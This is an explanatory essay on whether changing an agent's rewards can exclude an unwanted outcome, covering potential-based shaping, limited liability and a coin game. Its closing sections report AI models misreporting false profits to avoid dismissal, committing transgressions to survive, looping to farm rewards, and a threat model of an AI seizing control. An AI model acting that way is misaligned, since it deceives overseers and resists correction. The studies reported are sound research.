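# Whether changing an agent's reward can guarantee that it never produces a chosen outcome

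## The question stated exactly: agents, outcomes, rewards and the word "never"

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, which depends on what happened. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. The principal is the person or body that chooses the rewards. Suppose the principal wants one particular outcome never to occur, and can change nothing except the rewards. The obvious remedy is to penalize that outcome heavily. In simple cases this prevents the outcome entirely, in others it only makes the outcome rarer, and sometimes it has no effect.

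Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) state the question precisely in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. They study an agent with a budget that rises with rewards and falls with losses, and the task ends when the budget reaches zero. They state that if the agent has two actions with no possible outcome in common, some change to its rewards will keep the probability of a chosen outcome at zero. They also conclude that penalising an unwanted outcome is not an effective way to discourage it in such agents. How widely that conclusion applies depends on the setting and on what "never" means.

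The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards along one run.

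A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives every action a probability in each state. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. There can be more than one, so *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) often refers to the set of optimal policies. Tasks that end have terminal states, which the agent cannot leave and where it earns no further reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues use a closely related model, in which the agent adds up undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

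Jarne Ornia and colleagues make the reward depend on the outcome of the action. Each action a has an outcome distribution, p_a, which gives the probability of every outcome on a finite list. A reward modification is any change to the rewards of those outcomes, whether a penalty that lowers one or a bonus that raises one. They let the principal set a different reward for each outcome and each level of the agent's budget, but not for each action, because they assume the principal has limited ability to observe or interpret what the agent does. This restriction matters because a principal who could see the actions could penalize the dangerous one directly, which would be much easier.

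### An assistant with three kinds of answer

The running example in the same paper is an AI assistant that helps a person with a complex problem. The person ends up very dissatisfied, dissatisfied, neutral or satisfied, with rewards of −100, −20, 1 and 10 respectively. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate and rather shallow answer, or give an extreme answer that goes into great depth. It estimates the following probabilities.

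| Action | Very dissatisfied (−100) | Dissatisfied (−20) | Neutral (1) | Satisfied (10) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 7 |
| Extreme answer | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 4.5 |

The last column shows the sum of each reward multiplied by its probability. Asking always gives 1. The moderate answer gives 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = −2 + 9 = 7, and the extreme answer gives 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 10 = −5 + 9.5 = 4.5.

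The principal wants the outcome "very dissatisfied" never to occur. This is the designated outcome, Y'. The support of an action is the set of outcomes that have a probability above zero under that action: {neutral} for asking, {dissatisfied, satisfied} for the moderate answer, and {very dissatisfied, satisfied} for the extreme one. Two actions overlap if their supports share an outcome. The moderate and extreme answers overlap because either can leave the person satisfied. Asking overlaps with neither.

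An avoiding action is one under which Y' has probability zero. Asking is an avoiding action, and so is the moderate answer, even though it overlaps with the action that produces Y'. Overlap and avoidance are therefore separate properties. They are easy to confuse because the principal wants avoidance, while the condition in the Oxford result concerns overlap.

A reward modification achieves exclusion if Y' has probability exactly zero under every policy that is optimal for the modified reward. This must hold for every optimal policy because actions can tie. If two actions tie for the highest expected reward and only one of them can produce Y', an agent that picks that one is still optimal, so the principal has no guarantee.

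### What "never" might mean

Exclusion is one of four claims a principal might have in mind. It concerns a probability of exactly zero under optimal policies, which may differ from the policy an agent has learned.

"Never" could instead mean that Y' is as improbable as any policy could make it. If the assistant could give only extreme answers, the lowest achievable probability of Y' would be 0.05. No reward modification would lower it, because rewards affect which action the agent chooses but not the probabilities of the outcomes that follow. Exclusion is possible only where the lowest achievable probability is zero.

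A principal with some tolerance for risk might ask that the outcome's probability stay below a level such as one in a hundred. An assistant that gives the extreme answer one time in ten and the moderate answer otherwise produces a very dissatisfied person with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. This meets the demand but does not exclude the outcome.

Finally, people say "never" when they mean that an outcome did not occur in a finite number of trials. The assistant just described has about a 61% chance of getting through 100 independent conversations without a very dissatisfied person (0.995 to the power 100). If an outcome does not occur in 100 independent trials, we can conclude only, at 95% confidence, that its probability is below about 3%. Although an outcome with probability zero will be absent from any finite number of trials, its absence does not prove that its probability is zero.

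An agent can also avoid an outcome in every test for reasons that have little to do with safety. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents on a nine-by-nine grid to reach a goal on the far side of a line of lava with one gap in it. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. When agents trained on the plain task reward always took their most probable action, none of the final test episodes ended in lava, but this was partly because in 38% of them the agent went round in a loop until time ran out. When the same agents drew their actions at random, in the proportions that their policies gave, 1.8% of episodes ended in lava.

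### One choice, and an agent that bears every loss

In the simplest setting, the agent makes a single choice from a finite list of actions, bears any loss in full, and has at least one action available that avoids the outcome. A large enough penalty then always ensures that it never produces the outcome.

With the rewards in the table, the principal doesn't need to do anything, because the assistant prefers the moderate answer, at 7, to the extreme one, at 4.5. If the moderate answer is removed, the assistant prefers the extreme answer, at 4.5, to asking, at 1, and produces Y' one time in twenty. A penalty P on Y' lowers the expected reward of the extreme answer by 0.05P and does not affect asking. The assistant then prefers asking when 4.5 − 0.05P < 1, which means P > 70. At exactly 70, the two actions tie and exclusion fails.

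For the general proof, let r(a) be the expected reward of action a before the penalty, and let a₀ be the best action that avoids the outcome.

1. A penalty P leaves a₀ with r(a₀), and gives every action a that can produce Y' the expected reward r(a) − P·p_a(Y').
2. If P is larger than [r(a) − r(a₀)] / p_a(Y') for every such action, then each of them is worse than a₀, so no optimal policy ever uses one.

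Because the list of actions is finite, the largest of these ratios is a finite number. That number is the penalty threshold of the problem, or zero if it comes out negative. (When it is negative, the agent already prefers an avoiding action, as the assistant does with its full list.)

The threshold penalty is the extreme answer's advantage over asking divided by the probability that it produces Y', so a rarer outcome needs a larger penalty. Here the advantage is 3.5 and the probability is 0.05, which gives a threshold of 70. If the extreme answer kept that advantage but produced Y' only one time in two thousand, the threshold would be 7,000. This is somewhat awkward for a principal who worries about rare disasters, but in the plain case the principal only has to choose a bigger number.

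The proof assumes nothing about whether actions share outcomes. With all three actions on the list, the moderate and extreme answers share an outcome, but a penalty on Y' still separates them because it applies only to the outcome they don't share. If the principal had originally given "very dissatisfied" a reward of only −20, the extreme answer would be worth 8.5, more than the moderate answer. Lowering that reward below −50 would make the moderate answer worth more.

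A bonus can replace the penalty here. Raising the reward of every outcome except Y' by some amount B has the same effect as penalising Y' by B and then adding B to all the outcomes, and adding the same number to every outcome doesn't change any ranking. Penalties and bonuses are therefore equivalent for a single choice with full liability, but not under limited liability, where the agent can lose no more than it has.

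Whether a penalty can exclude Y' can depend on whether the agent's list of actions is finite. Suppose that the agent can set the probability p of Y' anywhere between 0 and 1, roughly as a driver chooses a speed, and that running the risk brings it √p of other reward. Under a penalty P of at least one half, the agent maximises √p − Pp by choosing p = 1/(4P²). A penalty of 5 reduces the probability to one in a hundred, and a penalty of 50 reduces it to one in ten thousand. No penalty reduces it to zero, although the agent is free to choose p = 0, because √p is larger than the expected penalty Pp when p is small enough. The principal can therefore meet any stated level of risk above zero but cannot achieve exclusion. Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume finitely many actions, which removes this difficulty from their model.

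### Potential-based shaping

Jarne Ornia and colleagues use the phrase "shaping function" for any change the principal might make to the reward. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, reward shaping usually means adding reward to help an agent learn faster. Its best-known form, potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so a principal cannot use it to exclude an outcome.

The form was developed to fix a particular failure. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for heading towards the goal but did not penalize it for heading away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), illustrates the problem with a numerical example. Every step gives a reward of −1, and a step in the right direction adds 3. One step forward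 and one step back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, which the agent can collect repeatedly, while reaching the goal gives 100 only once.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed the cure in 1999, which is to take the bonus back when the agent goes back. Choose a function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. For each move from a state s to a state s′, add to the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

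In the bicycle problem, with no discounting, a step forward still earns the extra 3, but a step back now loses 3 on top of its ordinary penalty. The round trip totals −2, the same as before the bonus was added.

The same cancellation happens along any path. Over three steps the extra rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

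The potential of each state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel (a telescoping sum) and the total after T steps is γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a terminal state's potential has to be zero because each transition removes the potential that the one before it added, and no transition follows a terminal state. In a task that never ends, γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The return of every policy from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

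The 1999 theorem also has a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states carefully. Extra rewards on transitions must have this same form if they are to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the transitions or the original rewards. The only exceptions are multiplying the whole reward by a positive number and adding a constant to it.

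If some optimal policy produces Y' before the shaping, that policy is still optimal afterwards and produces Y' with the same probability, so the shaping does not exclude Y'. In the example of the assistant's single choice, the four outcomes are terminal and have potential zero, so the extra reward is −Φ(s₀) for all four. With Φ(s₀) = −5, the three expected rewards rise from 1, 7 and 4.5 to 6, 12 and 9.5, and the gaps between policies stay the same. Klassen makes the more general point that the identity holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

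The principal could give Y' a negative potential, say −c, even though Y' is terminal, but every episode that ends in Y' after T steps would then lose γ^T·c. This amounts to an ordinary penalty, and the theorem no longer covers it.

Some modifications outside the potential form do not change what an optimal agent does. In the version of the example with only two actions, a penalty of 50 on Y' does not have the potential form, but the extreme answer still scores higher, 2 to 1. The theorem's converse concerns a guarantee that must hold for every task. Skalse and colleagues work out the wider set of changes that preserve the optimal policies in one given task, and this set includes penalties below the threshold.

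A reward that cannot alter the optimal policy can still be useful because it can alter how quickly the agent finds one. Many learning algorithms keep a table of estimates, called Q-values, of the future reward that follows each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives the shaping reward with one that receives no extra reward but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for each state s. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates. Their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the two learners choose alike if their choices depend only on the differences between the estimates for actions in the same state. On this account, the potential is a starting guess that reduces exploration if it is good and can cause a lot of wasted exploration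 if it is poor. The proof covers learners that store a table, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it carries over unchanged to neural networks.

A well-chosen potential also helped in the lava experiments by Khabibullaev and Dandekar, which used neural networks. A potential based on the shortest path around the lava sped up learning. The average score on a 0-to-1 measure of success over the whole of training rose from 0.56 to 0.84. The evidence for this improvement is borderline (p = 0.0499), but it is stronger in a second version where the agent saw less of the grid. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit.

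Neither potential protected the agents from the lava while they were learning. During the first 500,000 training steps, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line one. The cause is the rule about terminal states. Both potentials are negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, and lava ends an episode just as the goal does, so a step into lava removes all the negative potential at once. Halfway along the path, with the straight-line potential, that step earns an extra 0.5, against about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode the extra rewards add up to the same total however it ends, so entering the lava is never optimal, but an agent that still acts almost at random has not yet learned this.

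Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried the obvious fix of lowering the potential of the squares next to the lava, but 56.3% of early episodes still ended in lava, no better than before. These death rates are exploratory results from ten training runs per condition, so I would not rely on the exact figures. But the failure is what we would expect from the telescoping sum for an optimal agent, because when the agent leaves such a square, it regains whatever it lost by stepping onto it, even if it leaves by entering the lava.

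The lowest rate, 7.7%, came from a bonus without the potential form, which rewarded each step towards the goal but did not penalise steps away. None of the ten agents trained with it on the lava grid learned to reach the goal. They went round in loops collecting the bonus, much as the bicycle agent did in 1998.

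## Costs the agent does not bear

The proof that a large enough penalty always works assumes that the agent bears all of any loss. Under limited liability, an agent can lose only what it has, and someone else bears the rest. When a company goes bankrupt owing more than it owns, for example, its creditors bear the difference. The agent has no reason to care how large that difference is, so increasing a penalty beyond what the agent has to lose doesn't influence it any further.

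Jarne Ornia and colleagues study this with a version of the survival bandit. A bandit problem, which takes its name from slot machines, is one in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random payoffs. The survival bandit, which Perotto and colleagues described in 2019, adds the budget that ends the task when it runs out. If the budget is b_{t−1} before step t and the step produces outcome Y, the new budget is

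b_t = b_{t−1} + max(−b_{t−1}, R(Y)).

A loss larger than the budget therefore only takes the budget down to zero. The reward that the agent actually experiences is the clipped reward,

R̃(Y, b) = max(−b, R(Y)) if b is above zero, and 0 if b is zero.

The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of clipped rewards over the steps that remain. The value of holding budget b at step t is

v_t(b) = E[R̃(Y, b)] + Σ P(b′ | b)·v_{t+1}(b′),

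where the sum runs over the positive budgets b′ that might follow. The first term is the clipped reward from the current step. It makes gambles with a terrible downside look better than they are. The second term is the value of surviving. It makes the agent cautious, because a budget of zero contributes nothing to the sum.

### One round left

In the AI assistant example, the budget is the person's accumulated satisfaction, and the person ends the conversation if it runs out. Suppose that one round is left and the budget is 10. The rewards of −20 and −100 then both become −10. The moderate answer is worth 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the extreme answer is worth 0.05 × (−10) + 0.95 × 10 = 9. Asking for detail is still worth 1. The assistant therefore gives the extreme answer, the only one that can produce the designated outcome, "very dissatisfied".

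If the principal lowers the reward for that outcome from −100 to −1,000,000, the assistant's actual reward is still −10, and it still gives the extreme answer. The table shows how the comparison changes with the budget in the last round.

| Action | b = 10 | b = 20 | b = 50 | b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Extreme answer | 9 | 8.5 | 7 | 4.5 |

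When the budget is below 50, the extreme answer is better for the assistant, however large the penalty on Y'. The extreme and moderate answers tie at 50, and above that the assistant gives the moderate answer without any further penalty. If asking for detail were the only alternative to the extreme answer, the reward for Y' would have to fall below −170 before the assistant asked, as it did with full liability. Under limited liability, the budget would also have to exceed 170, because the assistant cannot lose more than its budget.

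The best value in each column falls from 9 to 7 as the budget grows. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that, in the last round, a larger positive budget never increases the expected reward still to come, because it exposes the agent to more of its losses.

### The most that an outcome can cost

When more rounds are left, running out of budget also costs the agent its future rewards. To see how much Y' can cost in total, compare it with an uneventful outcome that has a reward of zero. After the uneventful outcome the agent keeps b and can expect a further v_{t+1}(b). After Y', with an unlimited penalty, it has lost b and can expect nothing more. The difference is

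b + v_{t+1}(b),

the budget plus the value of continuing. An action that produces Y' with probability p therefore carries an expected cost from Y' of at most p times this amount. If the action's other advantages are worth more, no penalty on Y' will stop an optimal agent from choosing it.

For the assistant with a budget of 10, the ceiling is 10 with one round left, 19 with two and about 27 with three. So the assistant's interest in continuing gives the principal some deterrence, but none of that deterrence comes from the size of the penalty.

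The deterrent is also the same for both failures. At any budget up to 20, a dissatisfied person and a very dissatisfied one both end the conversation, and the assistant loses the same amount in either case. The moderate answer ends the task one time in ten and the extreme answer one time in twenty. The extreme answer therefore has a higher clipped reward and a better chance of continuing the task, so it is better for the assistant however many rounds remain. The principal regards one failure as five times as bad as the other, but this difference does not affect the assistant's reward.

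Clipping limits how much an agent can lose but not how much it can gain, so Jarne Ornia and colleagues rely on bonuses for their result about actions with no outcome in common.

### Budget and time remaining

Four results describe how an optimal agent behaves as its budget and remaining time vary. Lemma 1 shows that, at each step, there is a budget above which the agent chooses the action with the highest expected unclipped reward. This threshold falls as the end approaches. The proof uses a budget equal to the largest absolute reward times the number of rounds left, which ensures that no run of losses can be clipped. For the assistant with three rounds left, a budget of 300 is enough.

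This bound is higher than necessary, since anything above 50 was enough in the last round. It also grows with the penalty, so a principal who sets the reward for Y' at −1,000,000 would need to give the assistant a million for every remaining round before the lemma applied. Lemma 1 therefore doesn't help a principal who hopes to make up for a small budget with a large penalty.

Theorem 1 gives a condition for caution at small budgets. Let β be the smallest amount by which the safest action's chance of surviving the current step exceeds that of any other action. Let ε be the most immediate clipped reward that the agent gives up by choosing it. Let v̄ and v̲ be the largest and smallest values of continuing, over positive budgets. The agent chooses the safest action if

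β ≥ (ε + v̄ − v̲) / v̄.

If continuing is worth the same amount, V, at every positive budget, the safer action raises the agent's expected future reward by βV and lowers its immediate reward by ε, so it is worth choosing when β is at least ε/V. The extra term is there because a larger budget may be worth more. V is usually large over a long horizon, so even a small improvement in the chance of survival can outweigh an immediate gain.

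Theorem 2 concerns survival to the end of the horizon instead of survival of the next step. It rests on a convenient fact about runs that end in ruin: whatever happened along the way, their clipped rewards add up to exactly −b. If an action gives a probability P of surviving to the end, and an expected total of ν when the agent does survive, its value is

νP − b(1 − P).

Now let β be the difference in P between the safest action and a riskier one, and let ε be the amount by which νP is higher for the riskier one. The agent prefers the safest action when β ≥ ε/b. (In the paper's statements of both theorems, ε has the two actions in the opposite order. The arguments hold only with the order given here.)

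Risk-seeking behaviour is the subject of Theorem 3. Define an action's optimistic reward, R̂(a), as the sum of its non-negative rewards multiplied by their probabilities, and let ā be the action for which this is highest. If the budget is so small that any possible loss would exhaust it, the agent chooses ā over another action a when

R̂(ā) − R̂(a) ≥ v̄·P(no loss under a) − v̲·P(no loss under ā) + b.

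In the last round, continuing has no value, so the condition reduces to R̂(ā) − R̂(a) ≥ b, which does not depend on the size of the possible losses. The assistant's optimistic rewards are 1, 9 and 9.5, so Theorem 3 guarantees that it prefers the extreme answer to the moderate one at budgets up to 0.5. The table shows that it does so at every budget below 50, so the theorem proves risk-seeking for only a small part of the range in which it occurs.

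An agent with a small budget may gamble or play safe, depending on how much time it has left. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found the same pattern in a randomly generated problem with ten actions and 41 outcomes. Over short horizons, agents with low budgets had a higher expected clipped reward than the best action would have earned under full liability. Over long horizons, their expected clipped reward was lower because they accepted lower rewards to survive.

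### When the principal looks further ahead than the agent

A principal may care about a longer future than the agent takes into account. This can happen because the principal set the horizon too short, or because the agent cannot plan any further, since the computation grows with the number of steps. The agent then underestimates what it would lose by running out of budget, and it takes risks that a more far-sighted agent would avoid.

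Extending the horizon helps because every extra round in which the agent expects to earn something adds to the value of continuing. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra rounds needed to make a safer action optimal is roughly proportional to the agent's current optimal value divided by how much the safer action raises the chance of surviving the next step. If the two actions are almost equally likely to end the task, the horizon has to be very long. In their computed example, the agent stops choosing the risky action at a horizon between 100 and 200 rounds, and few conversations last that long.

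A longer horizon also makes the agent avoid ruin in general, which may not be what the principal wants. With a small budget, the assistant will eventually ask for detail round after round to build up the person's satisfaction. But if the assistant cannot ask, the longer horizon only strengthens its preference for the extreme answer over the moderate one. Discounting can shrink distant rewards, so the principal also has to make sure they still count.

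### Two coins

Jarne Ornia and colleagues build a game from two coins that makes the effects of the penalty and the horizon easier to check. The silver coin always pays 1, while the golden coin pays 10 or loses 10 with equal probability. An agent that bears all its losses has no reason to flip the golden coin, which is worth zero on average. But suppose the agent starts with a budget of 1, has three rounds to play and must stop at zero.

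Backward induction finds the best plan by solving the last round first, then using the answer to solve the one before it. The values below are expected final budgets. Maximising them also maximises total clipped reward, because the two differ only by the starting budget.

1. In the last round, silver turns a budget of b into b + 1. For budgets up to 10, gold is worth (b + 10)/2, since a loss leaves nothing. Gold is therefore better below 8, silver is better above 8, and they tie at 8.
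2. If the agent took silver in the first round, it enters the second with 2. Taking silver again gives it 3, which is worth 6.5 in the last round. Taking gold gives it 12 half the time, which is worth 13, so gold is also worth 6.5. If the agent instead won with gold in the first round, it enters the second with 11. Silver is then worth 13. Gold leads either to 21, which is worth 22, or to 1, which is worth 5.5, and the average is 13.75.
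3. In the first round, silver is therefore worth 6.5 and gold is worth half of 13.75, which is 6.875.

The agent flips the golden coin first, and if it wins, it flips that coin again. A principal who had to cover the excess losses could expect to gain only 0.25 from this plan, compared with 3 from three silver coins.

Suppose the designated outcome is a losing flip and the principal makes its penalty unlimited. An agent with 11 no longer wants to gamble again, because a loss would now take everything. This lowers the value of starting with gold from 6.875 to 6.5, which only ties it with silver. An agent that takes silver in the first two rounds has 3 in the last round and still prefers gold then. Every optimal plan includes at least one flip of the golden coin, so even an unlimited penalty does not exclude the designated outcome.

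More rounds do achieve this here. With the original rewards, gold is an optimal first choice, sometimes tied with silver, when there are eight rounds or fewer. With nine rounds, silver is strictly better at every step. Choosing silver, the safe coin, gradually builds up a budget that the agent could lose by choosing gold. The agent reaches the last round with a budget of 9, and gold is worth choosing only at 8 or below. Over ten rounds, starting with silver is worth 11 and starting with gold is worth 10.

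### Language models near ruin

Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the same game to five language models current in 2025. Three were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer: OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were not reasoning models. With ten rounds to play, all five chose silver. With three rounds and permission to compute as long as they needed, the three reasoning models chose gold, while the other two chose silver. When the instructions told the reasoning models to answer quickly and intuitively, all three switched to silver.

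The results fit the idea that a model can exploit limited liability only after working out its value. However, Jarne Ornia and colleagues say they do not intend the test to give statistically significant or quantitative results. They print one answer for each model and condition, and leave a thorough experiment to future work.

The printed answers also show that a model can make the predicted choice without the predicted reasoning. In the three-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the backward induction correctly, and o3 reported the right values for both coins. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that a loss would leave it with −$9, referred to a careful calculation that it did not show, and chose gold. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose silver but counted a loss as the full $10, although it had only $1. It therefore calculated an expected return of 4.5 for starting with gold, when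 the correct figure is 9, compared with 10 for silver. The prompt's wording may have contributed to these errors, because it specifies that the game stops when the model runs out of money, but not whether the model still owes the rest of a $10 loss.

Researchers have since run much larger experiments on models near ruin, though on somewhat different questions. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 each to play a slot machine on which players lose an average of 10% of each bet. With a fixed bet of $10, the models went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1% of their games. When they could choose any bet from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72%. The freedom to choose a new bet after a loss seems to matter most. Under a $70 limit, LLaMA-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to pick one bet and keep it, and in 85% when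 it could choose again each round.

Limited liability cannot explain these bankruptcies, because the model stakes its own balance and nobody else covers its losses. Its best policy is to stop immediately. A model may therefore take reckless risks near ruin without an incentive to do so, and a test that only counts risky choices would not distinguish these risks from the behaviour in Theorem 3.

A betting experiment with a very different scoring rule gave a similar result. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had five models bet through a season of English Premier League football, with instructions to maximise the long-term growth of their money. The score for each matchday is the change in the logarithm of the model's wealth. Because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, and the score is not clipped, the penalty for ruin is unlimited. Six of the 25 runs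 still ended with no money. Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to poor forecasts, made worse by bad management of the stakes. One model wrote a correct function for sizing its bets, never used it, and accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

Two papers also offer some evidence of survival-seeking. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models played poker at four levels of risk, with 30 runs of 100 hands at each level. They generally played more cautiously as the level rose, although a Gemini model hardly changed. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes agents in a simulated world that avoided danger even when this hindered the treasure hunt they had been told to carry out.

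But an agent can also protect its future by harmful means. In the prompt-only version of the experiment in *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash committed an average of 8.5 transgressions per run when resources were scarce, compared with 2.7 when they were plentiful. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) put four models in charge of a company's finances and warned them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal, which gave them a reason to hide losses as well as avoid them. All four reported the profitable years correctly, but each sometimes reported a false profit in the loss-making years.

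None of these experiments isolates limited liability. To do so, researchers would have to offer the same gamble twice, with the agent paying the whole loss in one version and someone else paying the excess in the other.

### The same problem in law and finance

Economists analysed limited liability before anyone applied it to AI agents. In 1986 Steven Shavell described the judgment-proof problem, which arises when people cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with assets of $10,000 who risks causing $1 million of damage can lose only $10,000, and so has too little reason to take care. The assistant has the same problem in its last round, when the only deterrent is losing its budget. One standard remedy is to require people to hold a minimum amount of assets before they do something dangerous, which is equivalent to raising b.

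Michael Jensen and William Meckling identified a related problem in company finance in 1976. The owners of an indebted firm can gain by replacing a safe project with a riskier one, even if the riskier one is worth less overall. They keep most of the gains if it succeeds, while the lenders bear much of the loss if it fails. Economists call this risk-shifting, and the agent that flips the golden coin does it too.

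Recent proposals try to give AI agents something to lose. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose "algorithmic corporations" that humans would own but AI systems would run. Each corporation would hold the money and computing power that its AI systems need for their goals, so a court could impose a penalty that mattered to them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect these corporations to obey the law out of self-interest. But an algorithmic corporation's losses would also be limited, in its case to its assets and future business, and a tempting enough gamble could be worth more than both.

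Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an extreme case, an AI system that owns nothing and so has little to lose from a failed attempt to seize control. The paper suggests paying such systems, which would forfeit future payments if they rebelled. But to deter a risk-neutral system that expects to succeed half the time, the payment would have to exceed half of the universe's resources. The paper therefore proposes training AI systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before.

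In its main example, wealth of w dollars has utility 1 − e^(−0.01w), which never exceeds 1. Suppose rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and the agent thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep their promise to pay it x dollars. Cooperation is then better when 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) exceeds 0.5, which requires a payment of about $394. Because the agent has so little to lose from a gamble, the proposal works by limiting what it can gain. The proposal fails if the agent thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay.

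An agent can also escape a cost unrelated to a budget. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an AI agent that divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The agent values both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task. When agents divert capacity, they collectively raise the probability of a loss that destroys part of every firm's income, but the loss does not affect their scores.

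Each agent in the model diverts capacity until the expected profit it gives up equals the gain in its score. If the common loss becomes more severe, useful work is worth less to the agent but the score is worth the same, so the agent diverts more. A larger loss can therefore make behaviour worse in Pinter's model, whereas in the survival bandit a loss beyond the budget has no further effect on behaviour.

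### Does a trained agent have a wallet?

A reinforcement-learning agent owns nothing. Its reward is a number that the principal's program sends to a learning algorithm, and the program can send −1,000,000 as easily as −10. One can therefore reasonably ask why limited liability should apply to a trained agent.

Limited liability does not apply to much of ordinary training. In the survival bandit, the task ends when the budget reaches zero, and the final loss is capped at the remaining budget. Only the second rule creates limited liability. If the principal keeps the first rule and drops the second, the assistant with one round left and a budget of 10 gives the moderate answer, and a large enough penalty on Y' works as it did under full liability.

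Ending an episode early does not by itself give the agent limited liability. If a robot's fall ends the episode with a reward of −1,000, the learning algorithm counts the full penalty. But termination changes how large the penalty has to be. An agent that expects more reward from continuing already has a reason not to fall. An agent with 50 steps left, each with a reward of −1, avoids a total of −50 by ending the episode, so it would be better off falling if the penalty were less than 50. The principal can still remove this incentive by choosing a larger penalty.

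Termination acts as limited liability when harm continues after the episode ends. For example, if a spill harms the principal by 1 per step for 1,000 steps, and the program deducts each step's harm from the agent's reward as it happens, an agent that causes the spill with five steps left loses only 5. Raising the penalty per step would help, but the agent would still bear only a small part of the damage. The principal can fix this by deducting the full 1,000 when the spill happens, if the program can recognise the spill.

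Clipping more often comes from a floor on the reward. In its 2015 work on Atari games, DeepMind limited every reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so an agent could not distinguish a large loss from a small one. A grader that marks answers from 0 to 10 has a similar effect if it gives 0 to both useless and dangerous answers. With a floor of −1 and the other rewards as before, the assistant would value the moderate answer at 8.9 and the extreme answer at 9.45.

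The principal may avoid the floor by rescaling the rewards. Dividing all four of the assistant's rewards by 100 brings them within the limit, and the moderate answer is again better, at 0.07 against 0.045. Since rescaling leaves the optimal policies unchanged, a floor matters only if the principal cannot shrink the other rewards to make room for the penalty. This may be the case when the rewards represent fixed quantities such as money or energy, which is how Jarne Ornia and colleagues interpret them.

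Some agents do have limited liability. A trading agent has it, whatever rewards its developer used in training, if a principal tells it to maximise the final balance of an account and a broker absorbs any debt. The language models in the coin game were in much the same position, because the prompt gave them a budget and a stopping rule.

The assistant's penalty for making someone furious depends on how the principal measures satisfaction. If the principal measures it only during the conversation, and a furious person leaves with 10 points of goodwill remaining, the assistant loses only those 10 points. If the principal surveys people afterwards and includes the full −100 in the reward, the assistant bears the whole loss and the penalty works again.

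## When actions share outcomes: what overlap prevents and what it only makes costly

A principal who can no longer make the designated outcome worse for the agent can still make the other outcomes better. Jarne Ornia and colleagues use this idea in Proposition 1, which considers a single step where the agent has a budget b. If two of the agent's actions have disjoint supports, meaning that no outcome is possible under both, then some change to the rewards makes the probability of Y' at that step exactly zero under the optimal policy.

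They write that because penalties are not effective under limited liability, the principal can only encourage outcomes that are "uncorrelated" with the unwanted one. If none exist, the principal has no guarantee that the agent will avoid the unwanted outcome. They also think that most problems will not contain two actions with disjoint supports, which would leave most principals without a remedy.

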